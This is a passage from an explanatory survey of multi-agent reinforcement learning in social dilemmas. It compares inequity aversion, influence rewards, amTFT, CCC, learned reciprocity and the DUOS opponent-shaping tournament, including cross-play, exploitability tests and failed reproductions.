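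If both cooperate, player 2 is 5 behind player 1. If player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates, it is only 2 behind. Defecting therefore gives player 2 the usual gain of 1 and also reduces its envy penalty by 3α, whereas in the symmetric game envy gives no reason to exploit a cooperator. Player 1 incurs a guilt penalty for being 2 ahead, even though player 2 is exploiting it.

Demir and colleagues found a related failure in a ten-player Harvest where apples were worth 0.5 to half the agents and 1.5 to the rest. The low-reward agents incurred such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the apples. To fix this, the researchers measured each agent's smoothed reward on a scale from the lowest to the highest value it had reached so far. In the table above, this scaling puts both players at 2/3 under mutual cooperation, so neither incurs an envy or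 guilt penalty. The researchers also let the designer give more influential agents larger social weights, and let agents pass on estimates of how others are doing so that no agent has to observe everyone. With these changes, both kinds of agent harvested actively and fired at each other less.

An agent that has only ever been exploited has a low maximum, so it can seem to be doing well on this scale. The scale also requires some agents to accept permanently lower rewards, a choice about fairness that the designer makes for them.

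*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also reports poor results for inequity aversion, in Cleanup and in a four-player Harvest where two agents start closer to the apples. Another way to handle unequal rewards is to have agents compare contributions instead. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) models how people play Cleanup using agents that are penalized for having a worse reputation than their peers and, to a lesser degree, for cooperating much more than their peers do.

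### Rewarding influence on other agents

Jaques and colleagues wanted a social reward that did not depend on seeing what others earn. Their agent receives a weighted sum of its reward from the environment and an influence reward, which measures how much its action changed the other agents' behaviour.

Suppose agent j sees agent k's action aₖ before choosing its own. Its policy then gives a probability p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) for each action aⱼ, where sⱼ is what j observes. The program replaces aₖ with each action ã that k might have taken instead, and averages j's resulting probabilities, with each ã weighted by how likely k was to take it. This average describes how j would behave if it knew nothing of k's choice. The influence reward is the difference between the two distributions, added up over the other agents:

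cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ), Σ_ã p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) · p(ã | sⱼ) ].

D is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which POLA also uses, though other measures worked about as well. If j ignores k, the two distributions are the same and k earns no influence reward. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's.

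The influence reward differs from opponent shaping in two ways. First, it rewards an agent for changing what others do next, not what they learn. Second, the agent is rewarded for any effect, "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets", as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) puts it, while a LOLA agent steers its opponent only in directions that raise its own return.

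### Three experiments on influence

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward with five A3C agents in Cleanup and Harvest. They searched at random for good settings and trained each method five times with the best ones. Their final collective rewards were:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
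| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

In the first experiment, only some agents were influencers. They chose their actions first, and the training program read the other agents' policies directly to compute the reward. One influencer worked best in Cleanup and three in Harvest. A second baseline let agents see each other's actions but gave no influence reward. It did better than plain A3C, though not as well as the influence reward in either game.

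In one Cleanup group, the influencer moved only when it was going for an apple, so an agent that could not see the apple field could tell from its movements whether there were apples there. The influencer had learned to signal without a message channel. However, the best setting in Cleanup also rewarded agents for being influenced, so part of their attention to the influencer came from that reward.

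The second experiment added a message channel. At each step, every agent sent one of a small set of symbols, which the others received at the next step. The influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose symbols, and the environment's reward alone trained the part that chose actions. In Cleanup, the best results came when the environment's reward was not used to train the choice of symbols. Baseline agents, which had the same channel but trained it on the environment's reward, showed almost no sign of responding to one another's symbols. Agents with the influence reward used their symbols more consistently and collected more reward for most of training. Listeners responded selectively, and a sender's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps.

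In the third experiment, agents didn't need access to each other's policies. Each agent trained an extra network to predict the others' next actions from its own view and everyone's last actions. The agent then used this network to estimate how the others would have acted if it had done something else. Because predictions about agents out of sight are unreliable, it was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see. The baseline, which trained the same predictive network without using it for a reward, did better than A3C, and adding the influence reward improved the results further. This version is the most useful for independently trained agents, since it requires only that they can observe each other's actions.

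Jaques and colleagues claim that influence outperforms inequity aversion, which is true of the best version for each game, but no single version does so in both. The learned model comes first in Cleanup but falls below inequity aversion in Harvest, while the other two versions beat inequity aversion in Harvest but fall below it in Cleanup. The advantage over the A3C and ablated baselines is better supported, because it remained when the researchers averaged over the five best settings and when they multiplied the collective reward by a measure of equality. They also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to eat, since having one fewer harvester makes the apples easier to preserve and inflates the score.

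There is little independent evidence. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, used PPO to compare several models with and without intrinsic rewards in Cleanup and Harvest. It found no conclusive effect, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. The thesis did not tune the settings, so its results reveal little about what the reward can achieve at its best, but they suggest that the benefit isn't easy to obtain.

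### Why should influence lead to cooperation?

Nothing in the formula favours cooperation. Suppose an IPD partner cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 10% of the time after the agent defects. An agent that chooses each action half the time earns an influence reward of 0.37 for either one. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time earns only 0.025 for cooperating, because the partner already expects it, and 1.24 for defecting. The influence reward therefore pushes a steady cooperator towards defecting occasionally, because the rarer action has the greater effect.

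An agent can also influence others in hostile ways, such as threatening them with the fining beam instead of pointing them to apples. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others non-cooperatively, and that the result may depend on the game and on the weight of the influence reward. They argue that rewarding influence should help agents discover coordinated behaviour because agents cannot coordinate without influencing each other, but this makes influence only a necessary condition for coordination.

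A simple game illustrates the helpful kind of influence. One agent is shut in a box, and the other can either let it out or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of games, usually within the first few steps. Freeing the trapped agent brought a burst of influence reward because that agent could suddenly do more. But the agent opening the box would have earned this reward whether or not the other's freedom was good for anyone, and it lost almost nothing by doing so. The game therefore checks that the reward works as designed, but it isn't a social dilemma.

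The argument is stronger for messages. A listener can ignore a symbol, and it learns its actions from the environment's reward alone, so it should respond only to symbols that help it earn more. To gain influence, a sender therefore has to be informative, and if the agents keep meeting, listeners will learn to ignore a sender that lies. Consistent with this, agents that were more open to influence also earned more themselves. Across 100 combinations of settings and training runs, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

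The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a well-trained network may be better at both understanding messages and collecting apples without one causing the other. The argument also shows only that messages help the listener, and in a social dilemma, helping the listener may harm the group. In Harvest, for example, a message that leads an agent to the last apples of a patch helps that agent and harms everyone else. Influence through messages did raise the collective reward in Harvest, so such harm did not outweigh the benefits there, but the argument doesn't rule out that it could elsewhere.

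Other methods tie influence more closely to a purpose. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) rewards an agent for bringing its teammates closer to their own targets, and adds a bonus for trying new behaviour. In a task where two agents had to find the same room, this method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the reward of Jaques and colleagues. But these agents shared a goal, so neither had a reason to defect. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) also uses influence to help groups explore, which is a different problem from getting them to cooperate.

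### Is the cooperation built into the reward?

A common objection to all these methods is that the designer supplies the preference that makes the agents cooperate. If the reward penalizes an agent for earning more than the others, its restraint doesn't show that self-interested agents can learn restraint. A designer who controls every agent could instead train them all on the sum of their rewards.

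The objection is correct about what the experiments prove. They show how to produce cooperation among agents whose goals one person can set, but they do not solve the problem that LOLA addresses, in which each agent optimises only its own reward. Hughes and colleagues, however, wanted to explain how people cooperate, and they treated the preference as part of the evidence because many people do seem to dislike unequal outcomes.

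But giving agents a social preference does not guarantee cooperation. Neither term directly rewards an agent for cleaning a river or sparing an apple, and envy promotes cooperation in Harvest but not in Cleanup. Training on summed rewards has its own problems. When Jaques and colleagues gave agents a large share of everyone else's rewards, no Cleanup group in which every agent earned something scored above 20.

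The objection is also weaker against envy in Harvest, where four of the five agents could be entirely selfish. They held back because the fifth fined them, which made restraint the more rewarding choice. Only the enforcer had the added preference. Each fine reduced its own reward while everyone shared the benefit, so a selfish agent would rather leave the enforcement to someone else. Hughes and colleagues report only group-level measures for Harvest, so we can't tell whether the enforcer received more or less reward than the agents it policed.

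Guilt is more vulnerable to a selfish newcomer. With two players, the damage is limited because a guilty agent's best reply to a defector is to defect, which it will do once it has learned whom it is facing. In larger groups, guilt towards the remaining cooperators can keep it cooperating. In the five-player example, with a guilt weight of 1 and no envy, each agent gets 1 if all are guilty and cooperate. If a selfish agent replaces one of them, it gets 2 and the others get 0.5 each, but those four keep cooperating because each would feel guilty towards the other three if it defected. If a second selfish agent replaces another, guilt is no longer strong enough to sustain cooperation, which breaks down until everyone gets 0.

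Hughes and colleagues saw the same weakness in Cleanup. They describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable and found that nearly the whole group had to be guilty for cooperation to succeed. A comparable test of influence would replace one trained agent with a selfish one and let it learn, but the three experiments measured groups that had trained together. A selfish newcomer could exploit the agents that sent messages in Cleanup without regard to their own reward by using their information and offering none in return.

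Choosing a reward is thus a game between designers, as choosing a learning rule was. Unlike with LOLA, a designer can gain by switching back to a selfish agent. In the five-player example, a designer whose agent belongs to a fully guilty group doubles its payoff, from 1 to 2, by removing the guilt. If all the designers do this, their agents' payoffs return to 0, so the designers now face the same dilemma that their agents originally faced.

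## Judging a partner by outcomes or by intentions

Guilty agents are easy to exploit because their restraint depends on how much the others earn, not on whether the others cooperate. A designer can instead build an agent that cooperates only while its partner does. Tit-for-tat does this in the IPD by copying the partner's last move. In Coin Game, however, cooperating takes many moves, so the agent needs another way to tell whether its partner is cooperating.

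Lerer and Peysakhovich have proposed two rival criteria for judging a partner. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which did well in their Coin Game tests, uses the partner's intentions. When the partner acts, the agent estimates what the partner could expect to gain. Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) uses outcomes, considering only the rewards the agent has received so far.

Both strategies use a fixed rule to switch between two policies that the designer trains beforehand in self-play. Policy C maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and policy D maximises only the agent's own. During play the agent doesn't learn, and it gets no extra reward for fairness or influence.

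### Keeping an account of the partner's gains

An amTFT agent compares each of its partner's actions with the action C would have chosen. If they differ, the agent estimates how much the partner gains from this single deviation, using either a learned value function or simulated continuations of the game, and adds the gain to the partner's debit. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent follows D for long enough to make the partner lose what it gained, and then returns to C.

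In the IPD, a partner that defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of -1, so its debit rises by 1. A round of mutual defection gives the partner 1 less than mutual cooperation would. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent therefore punishes one defection for one round, much as tit-for-tat does. With a threshold of 1.5, it ignores the first defection and punishes the second for two rounds.

In Coin Game, unfamiliar ways of moving were enough to set off the grim trigger. The amTFT agent avoids this failure because a harmless deviation adds almost nothing to the debit. But it has to see what its partner does, know the partner's rewards, and estimate small differences in value accurately. It infers the partner's intentions from the expected effects of an action, so taking the wrong coin by mistake adds as much to the debit as taking it on purpose.

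### Cooperating while one's own rewards are high enough

A CCC agent needs much less information during play. Peysakhovich and Lerer have it follow C while its average reward so far is above a threshold T, and D otherwise. Let ρ_CC be its long-run average reward when both players follow C, and ρ_CD its average when it follows C and its partner follows D. Then

T = (1 - α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where the slack α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the IPD, ρ_CC is -1 and ρ_CD is -3. With α = 0.1, the threshold is -0.9 - 0.3 = -1.2.

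Suppose the agent starts by cooperating. If its partner always defects, the agent gets -3 in the first round, falls below the threshold and defects from then on. If the partner defects only in the first round and cooperates afterwards, the agent defects for two rounds, which brings its average back to -1, and then cooperates again. The partner gets -3 in each of those two rounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this way of restoring cooperation "giving flowers to apologize".

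They prove two guarantees for the long run:

1. If the partner always follows C, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation.
2. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below T, the partner's own average is no higher than under mutual defection.

The second guarantee still allows a partner to gain by defecting occasionally. In the IPD, a partner that defects in slightly less than a tenth of the rounds keeps the agent's average reward above -1.2, so the agent never punishes it, and the partner earns about -0.9 per round instead of -1. The slack α is in effect the share of defections that the agent tolerates. The guarantees also do not protect the agent from a partner that is willing to lose reward to harm it.

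Neither guarantee covers two CCC agents that sometimes make mistakes. If one of them defects by accident in the opening round of the IPD, the other defects in the next round while the first cooperates. Each has then earned -3 over two rounds, an average of -1.5, so both defect from then on. The same accident after ten rounds of cooperation would bring no punishment, because a CCC agent judges its partner by the whole history of the game, and a single defection lowers the average less later on.

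The proof also depends on several assumptions about the game. Rewards must be ergodic, meaning that the long-run average reward from any pair of policies doesn't depend on where the game starts. Harvest breaks this condition because a patch stripped bare never recovers. If an unknown factor, such as a poor fishing season, scales both players' rewards, a CCC agent may mistake bad luck for defection by its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two players' rewards in such games, but the agent would then need to observe its partner's rewards.

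Cooperative policies must also be interchangeable. This condition fails in Cleanup if two agents from different pairs have both learned to eat while their partner cleans. Finally, an agent that mixes some selfish play into C must not do worse as a result when its partner cooperates. In an example from Peysakhovich and Lerer, agents cooperate by walking to the left side of a room and defect by walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching between the two ends up in the middle and gets nothing. To make the agent switch less often, they set a lower threshold for starting to defect than for returning to cooperation.

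Real games are too short for long-run averages to settle, so at each step the agent compares its total reward so far with the rewards from simulated games. In the formula, a low percentile of the rewards from cooperative games replaces ρ_CC, and the average reward from games against a defector replaces ρ_CD. This allows for chance, different starting positions and partners that cooperate slightly differently.

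### Fishery and two versions of Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed Fishery to hide the partner's actions. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, each on its own 5×5 grid, and neither can see the other's side. Young fish appear on both sides and swim across, maturing on the way. An agent earns 1 for catching a young fish and 3 for a mature one. An agent that leaves a young fish therefore gives up 1 and allows its partner to earn 3.

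Agents trained on their own rewards tried to catch every fish, while agents trained on the sum of rewards learned to leave the young ones. CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and they soon stopped cooperating with defectors. An agent can't see across the lake, but it can notice that too few mature fish arrive. It could not use amTFT directly, because amTFT judges a partner's actions, which the agent never observes.

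In the Pong Player's Dilemma, both players can see everything. Scoring a point earns 1 and costs the other player 2, so each point lowers the pair's total by 1. The cooperative policy is to hit the ball gently back and forth. To separate outcomes from intentions, the researchers added a risky version in which the player who concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is still 2. They kept the policies C and D from the plain version and compared the strategies by their payoff with a copy of themselves (SelfMatch), their safety against a defector (Safety) and their partner's gain from cooperating (IncentC):

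| Policy | Plain: SelfMatch | Plain: Safety | Plain: IncentC | Risky: SelfMatch | Risky: Safety | Risky: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | -18.4 | -12.3 | -0.7 | -23.6 | -12.8 |
| D | -5.9 | 0 | -18.4 | -5.8 | 0 | -22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | -4.6 | 3.3 | -0.2 | -12.2 | -5.7 |
| amTFT | -1.6 | -5.2 | 2.6 | -3.6 | -3.1 | 2.5 |

In plain Pong, CCC did slightly better than amTFT on all three scores, with far less computation. In the risky version, CCC's safety score fell from -4.6 to -12.2 and its incentive score from 3.3 to -5.7, so a partner did better by defecting. CCC cannot detect a defector until CCC itself loses something, and each point the defector scores has only a 10% chance of causing a loss. After ten such points, there is still a 35% chance (0.9^10) that CCC has lost nothing. The games lasted 1,000 steps, which was often too short for CCC to detect a defector from its losses.

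The intention-based agent, amTFT, kept its incentive score and was, if anything, safer. But its payoff with a copy of itself fell from -1.6 to -3.6, almost halfway to the -5.8 of two selfish agents. In principle, amTFT should behave the same way in both versions of the game, since the expected rewards are the same. But it estimates a partner's gain from sampled games, and rare losses of 20 make these estimates much noisier. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that it now needs large batches of simulated continuations. The payoff may have fallen because the agents punished each other for defections that hadn't happened.

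Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since C's safety score differs by 5.2 between the two versions even though the policies C and D are the same in both. CCC's scores drop by more than that, and its incentive score changes sign, which fits the mechanism. So the comparison supports the general view that an agent should rely on intentions when outcomes are noisy or slow to appear, and on outcomes when actions are hidden or hard to evaluate.

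### What people do when intentions and outcomes differ

Peysakhovich and Lerer explain the distinction with a game in which one player divides money by rolling one of two dice. The fair die usually produces an equal split and the unfair die usually doesn't, but each can produce either result. After an unequal split, a CCC agent would treat the roller as a defector even if they had chosen the fair die, while an amTFT agent would consider only which die the roller chose.

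In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice, which favoured a selfish, an equal or a generous split. The other player could then add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or take up to $9 away, at no personal cost. Of 30 responders, 11 based their response on the outcome alone, none on the choice of die alone, and 14 on both. The other five responded the same way regardless of the die or the outcome.

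On average, responders gave the roller $4.29 less after a selfish outcome than after an equal one, but only $1.47 less when the roller chose the selfish die instead of the fair one. Part of the outcome effect came from a dislike of unequal shares, whoever caused them. When the roller had no choice but to roll a single die with equal odds, responders still gave $2.17 less after a selfish outcome. This reduction was significantly larger when the roller had a choice of dice, which suggests that people also hold others responsible for accidents they had some control over.

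Peysakhovich and Lerer take these results as evidence that people rely on outcomes more than is optimal. But the experiment may be a poor guide to repeated games, because the two players met only once. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied repeated games in which chance sometimes changed a player's action but both players could see what the other had intended. Most people responded only to intentions, and they cooperated about as much as in games without such errors. When cooperation was especially profitable, some people excused an attempted defection if the outcome was good.

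In a repeated game, knowing a partner's intentions helps to predict what the partner will do next. *To Punish or to Leave* applied this reasoning to a two-dice game. The researchers expected people to consider both outcomes and intentions when punishing a partner, but only intentions when deciding whether to keep that partner. They concluded that the two decisions involve different mental processes. An agent designed to work well with people may therefore need to consider both outcomes and intentions, and the right balance probably depends on whether the players will meet again and what they can see.

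### Learning what to reciprocate

Switching between C and D requires a designer to train both policies in advance and makes cooperation all or nothing. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reciprocate by degrees in games with up to five players. Unlike amTFT and CCC, their method changes the reward.

They used two kinds of agents. An innovator learns from its own reward alone. An imitator gets an additional intrinsic reward for being as nice as the innovator:

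r_int = -(N_imitator - N_innovator)²,

where N is a discounted sum of how nice each agent's recent actions were. The square penalises an imitator for being nicer than the innovator as well as for being less nice.

One version used a hand-written definition of niceness, such as how often an agent removed waste in Cleanup. The other used a "niceness network" that learned from experience to estimate how much an innovator's action raises or lowers the imitator's expected return compared with the innovator's usual behaviour. Like amTFT's criterion, this one is based on expected effects, but it measures the effect on the imitator instead of the partner's gain. A defection in the standard IPD would count as a loss of 2 to the imitator under this measure, and as a gain of 1 to the partner under amTFT's.

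The imitator also applies the network to its own actions, to judge how it is treating the innovator. This works only if the two agents have the same actions, views and rewards, so in Coin Game the researchers had to swap the colours that the innovator saw. The network is unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, so the researchers penalised the imitator for acting very differently from the innovator.

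Imitators improved the results in Coin Game, but not as much as amTFT had. The network did learn to distinguish the two actions correctly, assigning an average value of -0.35 to taking the wrong coin and almost exactly 0 to taking one's own. Eccles and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the fact that a partner can learn more easily from amTFT's sharp switch to defection than from a gradual change in niceness.

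The five-player games had one innovator and four imitators. This arrangement can work because, as in the earlier five-player example, an innovator that cooperates gives up 1 but gets back 4 × 0.5 = 2 if all four imitators copy it. In Cleanup, the innovator learned to lead regular trips to the river, and several imitators followed. In Harvest, all the agents first became better at stripping the trees and later learned restraint. Selfish agents collected their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the game, whereas with perfectly steady harvesting the average would be halfway through. Groups with imitators came closer to steady harvesting and earned more.

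Further tests in Cleanup suggest that the innovator cooperated because the imitators responded to it. Agents that only copied the innovator's general policy, without the niceness reward, did no better than selfish agents. When several copies of a trained innovator learned together without imitators, cleaning and rewards soon fell, so the innovator had not acquired a lasting preference for cleaning.

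Every imitator in these experiments responds to the same leader, so they leave out a difficult part of group reciprocity, which is deciding whom to copy when some partners cooperate and others defect. The designer also controls four of the five agents, so the results don't show whether one reciprocator could discipline four selfish learners. Eccles and colleagues still have good reasons to expect difficulties for amTFT in such games. amTFT needs a good model of the game and cannot easily respond to partial cooperation, and training on the group's total reward in Cleanup may produce a cleaner or a harvester instead of a single cooperative policy. Eccles and colleagues suggest combining a learned measure of niceness with sharp switches between policies.

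### Is the reciprocity coded in by hand?

Foerster and colleagues object that reciprocity in amTFT and similar methods is "directly coded into the algorithm via heuristics" rather than learned, and that this limits how widely the methods apply. They are right about where the reciprocity comes from. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed their agents to answer defection with defection, so experiments with those agents cannot show that self-interested learners would discover this rule, as LOLA agents did in the IPD.

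The hand-coded methods are not necessarily less general in practice. The designer supplies the rule for switching, but the agents learn what cooperating and defecting involve, even from raw images in Pong. LOLA has a weaker record outside small games. After Zhao and colleagues corrected the bugs in its Coin Game program, it learned to take every coin. The more serious limits on the generality of amTFT and CCC come from their assumptions, such as that cooperative policies are interchangeable, and from the need for both players' rewards when training C.

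*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which an agent learns a cooperative policy and an adversarial policy during play from its own rewards. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to an action and uses its own value function to estimate what it would earn in the partner's place. The cooperative policy adds this estimate, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own expected return, and the adversarial policy subtracts it. In a single round of the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the partner's move held fixed, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the estimate by 2, so the cooperative policy cooperates if the weight is above 1/2.

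The agent switches between the policies based on a running total similar to amTFT's debit. Morri and colleagues report that one such agent led standard learners to cooperate in small repeated games and in CleanUp-Lite. The method works only for two players that have the same actions and face the same kind of game, and the agent must see the full state and its partner's moves. The designer must still supply the rule for switching.

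Unlike guilt, a hand-coded rule such as consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) can remove the temptation to switch back to a selfish agent. In plain Pong, a partner facing CCC earned 3.3 more by cooperating than by defecting, so a designer has no reason to enter an agent that always plays selfishly. This comparison used a fixed selfish policy, so it provides little evidence about a learner that searches for how much cheating CCC will tolerate.

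## Testing trained agents against unfamiliar partners

A high score in self-play is weak evidence of how agents would do with unfamiliar partners. Suppose a game has two equally good conventions, agents cooperate only if they follow the same one, and each training run settles on one at random. Every agent then succeeds with a copy of itself, but has only a 50% chance of succeeding with an agent from a different run.

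Cross-play detects whether agents depend on conventions peculiar to one training run. Researchers repeat the training with several random seeds, which fix the initial weights and other chance events, and pair the resulting agents in every combination. Five seeds give 25 pairings, five within the same run (self-play) and 20 between different runs (cross-play). *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports such a test for simulated drivers. Their cross-play scores closely matched their self-play scores, so the drivers did not depend on such conventions.

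Agents trained from different random seeds still share a learning algorithm, so *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) treats play with partners trained by other algorithms as a separate test. An unfamiliar kind of partner can completely change the outcome. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), large models always cooperated with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, but when they played a smaller model, both sides ended up defecting. Defecting was the right reply to the smaller model's defection, but nobody could have predicted this result from the large models' self-play.

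A round-robin tournament between methods covers more kinds of partner. LOQA and Advantage Alignment were both tested this way in Coin Game, but with fixed policies, so the test, like Melting Pot, could not show whether they can influence a partner that is still learning. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament in which the partners could keep adapting, and entered their own method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping).

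### How DUOS learns an update rule

LOLA's designers derived its update rule by hand. DUOS instead learns a rule by trial and error, and the rule then trains the agent's policy. In the two-action games, the agent starts with a random memory-one policy and plays a series of 20-round matches against one opponent. After each match:

1. A neural network, the meta-network, receives a summary of the match. For each of the five situations that a memory-one policy distinguishes, the summary gives how often the situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it, the agent's own probability of cooperating and its average reward.
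2. The meta-network combines this with the agent's own payoff table and a memory of earlier matches. It outputs how far to raise or lower the log-odds of cooperating in each situation.
3. The program adjusts a second network, which holds the policy, to match these changes.

To train the meta-network, Lee and colleagues added random noise to its outputs and played four series from the same starting policies. They reinforced the changes that led to higher later returns than in the other three series. This avoids differentiating through the opponent's learning. In the first stage, self-play and naive learners each had a weight of 40% in the training mixture, and partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected made up the rest. The researchers then repeatedly trained a new opponent to exploit the current rule and added it to the mixture.

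After training, the meta-network stays fixed and DUOS needs only its own payoffs and the moves it observes, which is less than LOLA, LOQA or Advantage Alignment require. During training, however, the program has full access to both policies, which it uses to compute exact returns.

Cooperation between copies in self-play also comes partly from a shared reward, as it did in Best Response Shaping. When two copies play each other, the training objective gives each credit for their average return, so the rule cannot gain by exploiting its own copy. This average is still a correct estimate of one copy's expected return in a symmetric game, since both copies use the same rule.

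### First overall, third in Coin Game

The tournament used five games, and each pair of agents in the two-action games played 50 matches. Lee and colleagues averaged each method's rewards over its opponents, leaving out self-play, and rescaled the averages so that the best method in each game scored 1 and the worst 0. Four methods played all five games:

| Method | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
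|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS has the highest mean, but only because of Chicken. Over the other four games, SHAPER averages 0.88 and DUOS 0.81. In Chicken, all the methods earned between 1.34 and 1.56 per round, so the rescaling magnifies the difference between DUOS (1.52) and SHAPER (1.35). The ranking is therefore weak evidence that DUOS is the better method in general.

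DUOS came third of five in Coin Game. Its learning rule there could only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between -1 and 1, with a separate number for each combination of coins the two players had last collected. Training pushed all these numbers to about 1, which made the rule ordinary policy-gradient learning without shaping. DUOS still ranked first among the entrants in Coin Game self-play, but its average reward was only about 0.01 per step. Agents that take coins regardless of colour would be expected to earn about 0, so the ranking is not evidence of cooperation.

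The IPD results are more informative. Lee and colleagues used payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, and in 99.8% by the end. Agents from different training seeds did about as well together as copies of the same agent did. DUOS averaged 2.93 in these pairings, close to the 3 that steady mutual cooperation earns.

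DUOS did much worse with other opponent-shaping methods, earning 2.58 against LOLA but only 1.93 against SHAPER, 1.73 against M-FOS and 1.28 against POLA. LOLA and POLA had to model their opponents from observed moves. These averages include the early matches, in which DUOS was still learning from a random start, but so does the 2.93 average. Neither self-play nor cross-play between seeds would have revealed this weakness.

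DUOS had the highest average in the IPD, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. An agent that scores 2.10 against its opponent's 1.30 wins the pairing but earns less than it would from mutual cooperation. Counting wins would therefore reward agents for keeping their partners' scores down.

### Methods that expect the other driver to swerve

In the tournament's version of Chicken, which has the payoffs given earlier, a player gets 0 for a crash, 1 for swerving alone and 4 for driving straight while the other player swerves. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which they taught to swerve. In the tournament, each earned about 3.9 per round against a naive learner.

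M-FOS earned 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26 when they played each other. Both kept driving straight, though either could have earned 1 by swerving. They also had the two lowest self-play scores in this game. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against naive learners. The results fit this explanation, but Lee and colleagues did not test it by changing the training partners alone. POLA's results fit a similar explanation. POLA had no earlier training, but its update assumes a naive opponent, and it also earned almost nothing against M-FOS and SHAPER.

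DUOS also crashed into them most of the time, because it used the rule it had learned in the IPD, where giving in to a defector never helps. A version trained on Chicken learned to swerve, which raised its reward against M-FOS from 0.11 to 0.98. In a tournament without SHAPER, its average reward rose from 1.81 to 2.11, so a designer who cares about reward should prefer this version. Its rank still fell from first to third, because M-FOS and POLA gained even more from its willingness to yield.

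### Opponents trained to exploit

A tournament tests an agent only against the strategies that its organisers entered. Researchers can search for more damaging opponents by training one specifically to exploit the finished agent. Aghajohari and colleagues recommend evaluating agents this way, and such a test, with a tree search as the opponent, exposed the weakness in POLA.

Lee and colleagues trained a small network that receives DUOS's current policy before each match and then chooses its own. They define exploitability as this opponent's return minus the return of a reference strategy against the same agent. The reference is random play in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the other games. Training DUOS against earlier exploiters reduced its exploitability in matching pennies from 0.38 to 0.14, and exploitability fell in all ten runs. In the IPD it fell only from 0.11 to 0.08, and in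 just three of five runs, so the drop could easily be chance.

A low exploitability value may mean only that the search failed to find a better exploiter. Low exploitability also does not make an agent a good partner. In Chicken, the version of DUOS that refused to yield had an exploitability of 0.02, compared with 0.89 for the version that swerved. Always defecting in the IPD is another policy that cannot be exploited but makes an agent a bad partner.

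### Reproducing the published scores

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for the other methods, and they set nearly all the criteria for success in advance. They reproduced several older results. Pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged -1.04 in the original IPD, close to the published -1.06, and M-FOS matched its published scores against a naive learner.

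Lee and colleagues excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment because neither learned its published policy in the required two of three runs. LOQA learned its policy, which resembles tit-for-tat, in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. Its inventors had not released code for the IPD experiment or reported the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs.

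These failures cast doubt on how reliably the two methods work in the IPD, but they do not refute the published results. Six runs of a reconstruction cannot show whether a method is fragile or was reconstructed incorrectly. The check also comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and was written by the inventors of a competing method. Neither team appears to have published a reply. Duque and colleagues have used Advantage Alignment for investment policies, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models, but neither paper is a response to the failed check.

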